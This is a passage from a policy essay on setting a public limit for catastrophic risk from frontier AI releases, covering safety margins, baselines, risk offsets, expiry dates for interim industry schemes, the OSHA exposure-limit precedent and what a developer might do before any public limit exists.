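The first problem is that nobody can estimate a risk of 5 in a million for an AI release. Auditors' best guess for a model might be 2 in a million, but they might think the true figure could be anywhere from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 10,000. The top of that range is twenty times the model's 5-in-a-million share.

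A safety margin is the usual answer. The EU's Code of Practice requires one, and Caputo and colleagues want larger margins where measurements are poor or the possible harm is severe. Yet *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers' frameworks often leave margins out. In the example, a margin wide enough to cover the auditors' whole range would allow only models whose risk, at the auditors' best guess, is about 1 in 10 million or lower. Whoever chooses the margin can therefore make the limit fifty times stricter or leave it as it was, without changing the assembly's number. For a loss of control over AI, the range would be wider still, because there is no relevant historical data.

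In practice, developers would follow capability thresholds, and only the experts' judgement would connect those thresholds to the risk level the public chose. One remedy is to send the thresholds back to the assembly before anyone uses them. The experts would explain in ordinary language what each threshold would let a model do, how sure they were, and what the downsides of a stricter one would be. Although members couldn't check the modelling, they could notice if the thresholds allowed something they had meant to forbid when they chose "1 in 10,000".

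Developers could also get around the limit through their choice of baseline. If each counts only the risk its new model adds to that of a rival's equally dangerous model, all of them can report using almost none of their allowance. Ziosi and colleagues warn that shifting baselines can let the total risk grow undetected. The scheme would need one fixed baseline for all developers, such as the risk on a particular date.

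Developers may also ask for credit for reducing risk elsewhere. Some industries accept a new risk if the company achieves an equal or greater reduction somewhere else. An AI developer could argue that its security tools prevent more attacks than its models enable, so it should get a larger share of the tolerated risk. That may be true, but if auditors can't measure the harm to within a factor of ten, they probably can't measure the prevented harm either. The developer could then offset as much risk as it wanted by choosing a generous estimate.

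Developers outside the scheme create another difficulty. Suppose a sixth developer refuses to join and adds a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000. That is ten times the 1 in 10,000 the assembly accepted from the whole industry. Read literally, the verdict now forbids the five members from releasing anything, although they have done nothing wrong and holding back won't make the outsider safer. If the members keep their shares anyway, the public faces a total risk of 11 in 10,000, which it never accepted. Neither the experts nor the industry body has any right to choose between these options. The assembly would have to say in advance what members may do if others ignore the limit.

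A combined scheme would still be a clear improvement on five private limits. Even a rough allowance would show when a developer had used up the risk allowed for the whole industry on one release. But the scheme would have less authority than the phrase "the public chose this number" implies, and the industry body should say so whenever it cites the assembly.

### Making the interim end

Temporary arrangements tend to last longer than planned. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk. As Raman and colleagues report, 27 countries and the EU also announced that they intended to set such thresholds before the Paris summit of February 2025. No numerical limit had followed by December 2026. Those who set up a private scheme should therefore expect its replacement to arrive late.

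How well an expiry date works as a safeguard depends on what happens to the limit when the date arrives. Developers that find the limit too strict have a reason to delay legislation if the limit will lapse, while those that find it comfortable have a reason to do so if it will continue unchanged.

Kornbluh mentions a cleverer arrangement, in which default rules take effect automatically if the regulator misses a deadline. Congress used it for hazardous waste in 1984, when it told the Environmental Protection Agency to set treatment standards by a series of dates. If any waste still had no standard after May 1990, companies would be banned from putting it in landfills. Neither the agency nor the industry wanted that, and the agency issued its last large set of standards just as the ban was due.

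An industry body could copy this by contract, for example by halving its members' allowance every year from 2029 until a legislature votes on the limit. Developers would then want a vote, though they would presumably lobby for a loose limit. The contract would be weaker than the original because members could leave the body, whereas a waste company couldn't leave US jurisdiction without closing its American plants. Requiring members to forfeit a large deposit if they leave would help.

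Developers could also commit now to accepting a risk limit set later by a public decision. This promise adds little if it only means obeying the law. It would be worth more if developers also promised not to challenge the limit in court, and to apply it in countries without their own limit and to models they use only internally. A promise not to lobby against the limit would be even more valuable, but much harder to get.

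The opposite danger is that a legislature adopts the private limit without really considering it, as happened with chemicals in American workplaces. The American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists, a private society of workplace-health specialists, published a list of recommended limits on workers' exposure to airborne chemicals. The federal government first applied the 1968 list to its contractors. In 1970, Congress created the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and gave it two years to adopt existing standards without the usual public procedure. In 1971, limits for roughly 400 substances became law for most of American industry.

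The quick adoption protected millions of workers who had no federal limits before, but it also made the limits hard to change. The society went on revising its list as evidence came in, while OSHA had to justify each change to the legal limits. In 1989 OSHA tried to tighten 212 of them and add 164 new ones in a single rule. A federal court threw out the whole rule in 1992 because the agency had not shown separately for each substance that the new limit was necessary and feasible. Most of the legal limits still date from the original list, and OSHA itself says many are outdated and don't protect workers adequately.

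AI law could go the same way. Stelling and colleagues note that emerging legislation builds companies' own safety frameworks into its reporting requirements. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes the companies' White House pledge as a path towards a standard for self-regulation. A busy legislature could easily take the industry's thresholds as its starting point without anyone having voted on the risk they permit.

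Legislators should therefore do more than copy an existing limit into law. They ought to vote on the specific number, after seeing at least one stricter and one looser alternative and hearing from people outside the industry. The law should also set a date for the next review and provide a quick way to tighten the limit. OSHA's experience suggests that without a quick way to tighten it, a limit may stay in force for fifty years.

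### What a developer should do in the meantime

Nobody has built this chain, so a developer with a finished model has to decide what to do without it. The developer could stop, follow the strictest credible limit anyone else has proposed, or use its own judgement and disclose it.

A company needs a right to impose danger on the public before it releases a dangerous model, but it needs nobody's permission to hold the model back, because that imposes no danger. If no one has the authority to accept the risk on the public's behalf, the company should wait until someone does. It wouldn't have to switch off its existing products. Kornbluh says that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders propose banning one activity, recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.

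Waiting harms patients too, but developers most often reply that their rivals would proceed anyway, so a careful company that stopped would let a careless one take the lead.

Whether this reply works depends partly on how much safer the careful developer is than its rival. In an invented example, the careful developer adds a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 and its careless rival adds 1 in 1,000. If the careful developer stops and nothing else changes, the total falls from 11 in 10,000 to 10 in 10,000. The total rises only if stopping makes the rival more than 10% more dangerous. This is quite plausible, because the rival might hire the careful developer's staff and lose a source of safeguards to copy. But if the two developers are equally careful, the rival would have to become more than twice as dangerous for the total to rise, which is much less plausible.

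So the reply works best for a developer that is far safer than its rivals, and most developers probably believe this about themselves. All five developers in the earlier example could carry on, each citing the other four as its reason. The reply also assumes that the rivals' behaviour is fixed, although they may be racing partly because this developer is. In a stag hunt, one company's visible restraint could persuade the others to hold back. Even when the reply succeeds, it justifies staying in the race but not any particular level of risk. A developer can keep working at the frontier and still delay a release until its safeguards are better.

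If a developer followed the strictest credible limit, it would no longer be choosing a limit that it profits from. When several bodies have reasonable but incomplete claims to decide, a developer that meets the strictest body's limit also meets the others'. A body with provisional legitimacy also has more right to tighten a limit than to loosen it, which is another reason to follow the strictest one.

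Following the strictest credible limit requires a test of credibility, because otherwise anyone who published a limit of zero could halt the industry. A credible source should at least be independent of developers, give public reasons and have considered the benefits as well as the harms. Even if every source is credible, the strictest limit tends to get stricter as more bodies publish one. If nine assemblies chose 1 in 10,000 and one chose 1 in a million, that one assembly would set the limit for everybody. A developer could reasonably follow the strictest limit that at least two independent bodies support.

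More immediately, no such body has yet published a numerical limit for AI. Developers could follow the red lines that scientists have proposed, or the strictest promise in any rival's framework, but both use vague terms that the company would have to interpret itself. Limits from other industries don't transfer well to a risk that affects everyone. For now, this option mostly gives developers a reason to pay for an independent assembly and accept its answer.

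The case for judgement with disclosure is largely Koessler and colleagues' case for stating a tolerance openly. Campos and colleagues add that most outsiders cannot work out a tolerance that a developer only implies through its choice of safeguards. Judgement with disclosure also avoids delaying useful models while waiting for a public process that may never happen.

However, a developer can disclose a risk without asking people whether they accept it. Disclosure is also much less useful after a release than before it, particularly for a model that anyone can download. For disclosure to be serious, the developer would publish its tolerance, its highest credible estimate of the risk and the strongest objections several weeks before release, and say what evidence would make it hold the model back.

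For catastrophic risks, the strictest credible limit seems the best default. Until one exists, a developer that can't rule out a substantial increase in catastrophic risk should hold the release back. If it wants an exception because of its rivals, it should first have to persuade evaluators chosen by someone else that going ahead would lower the total risk. It should also have to state in advance the point at which it would stop, whatever its rivals did. Disclosure should accompany every option, but it is enough by itself only when the possible harm is limited and the company can repair it.
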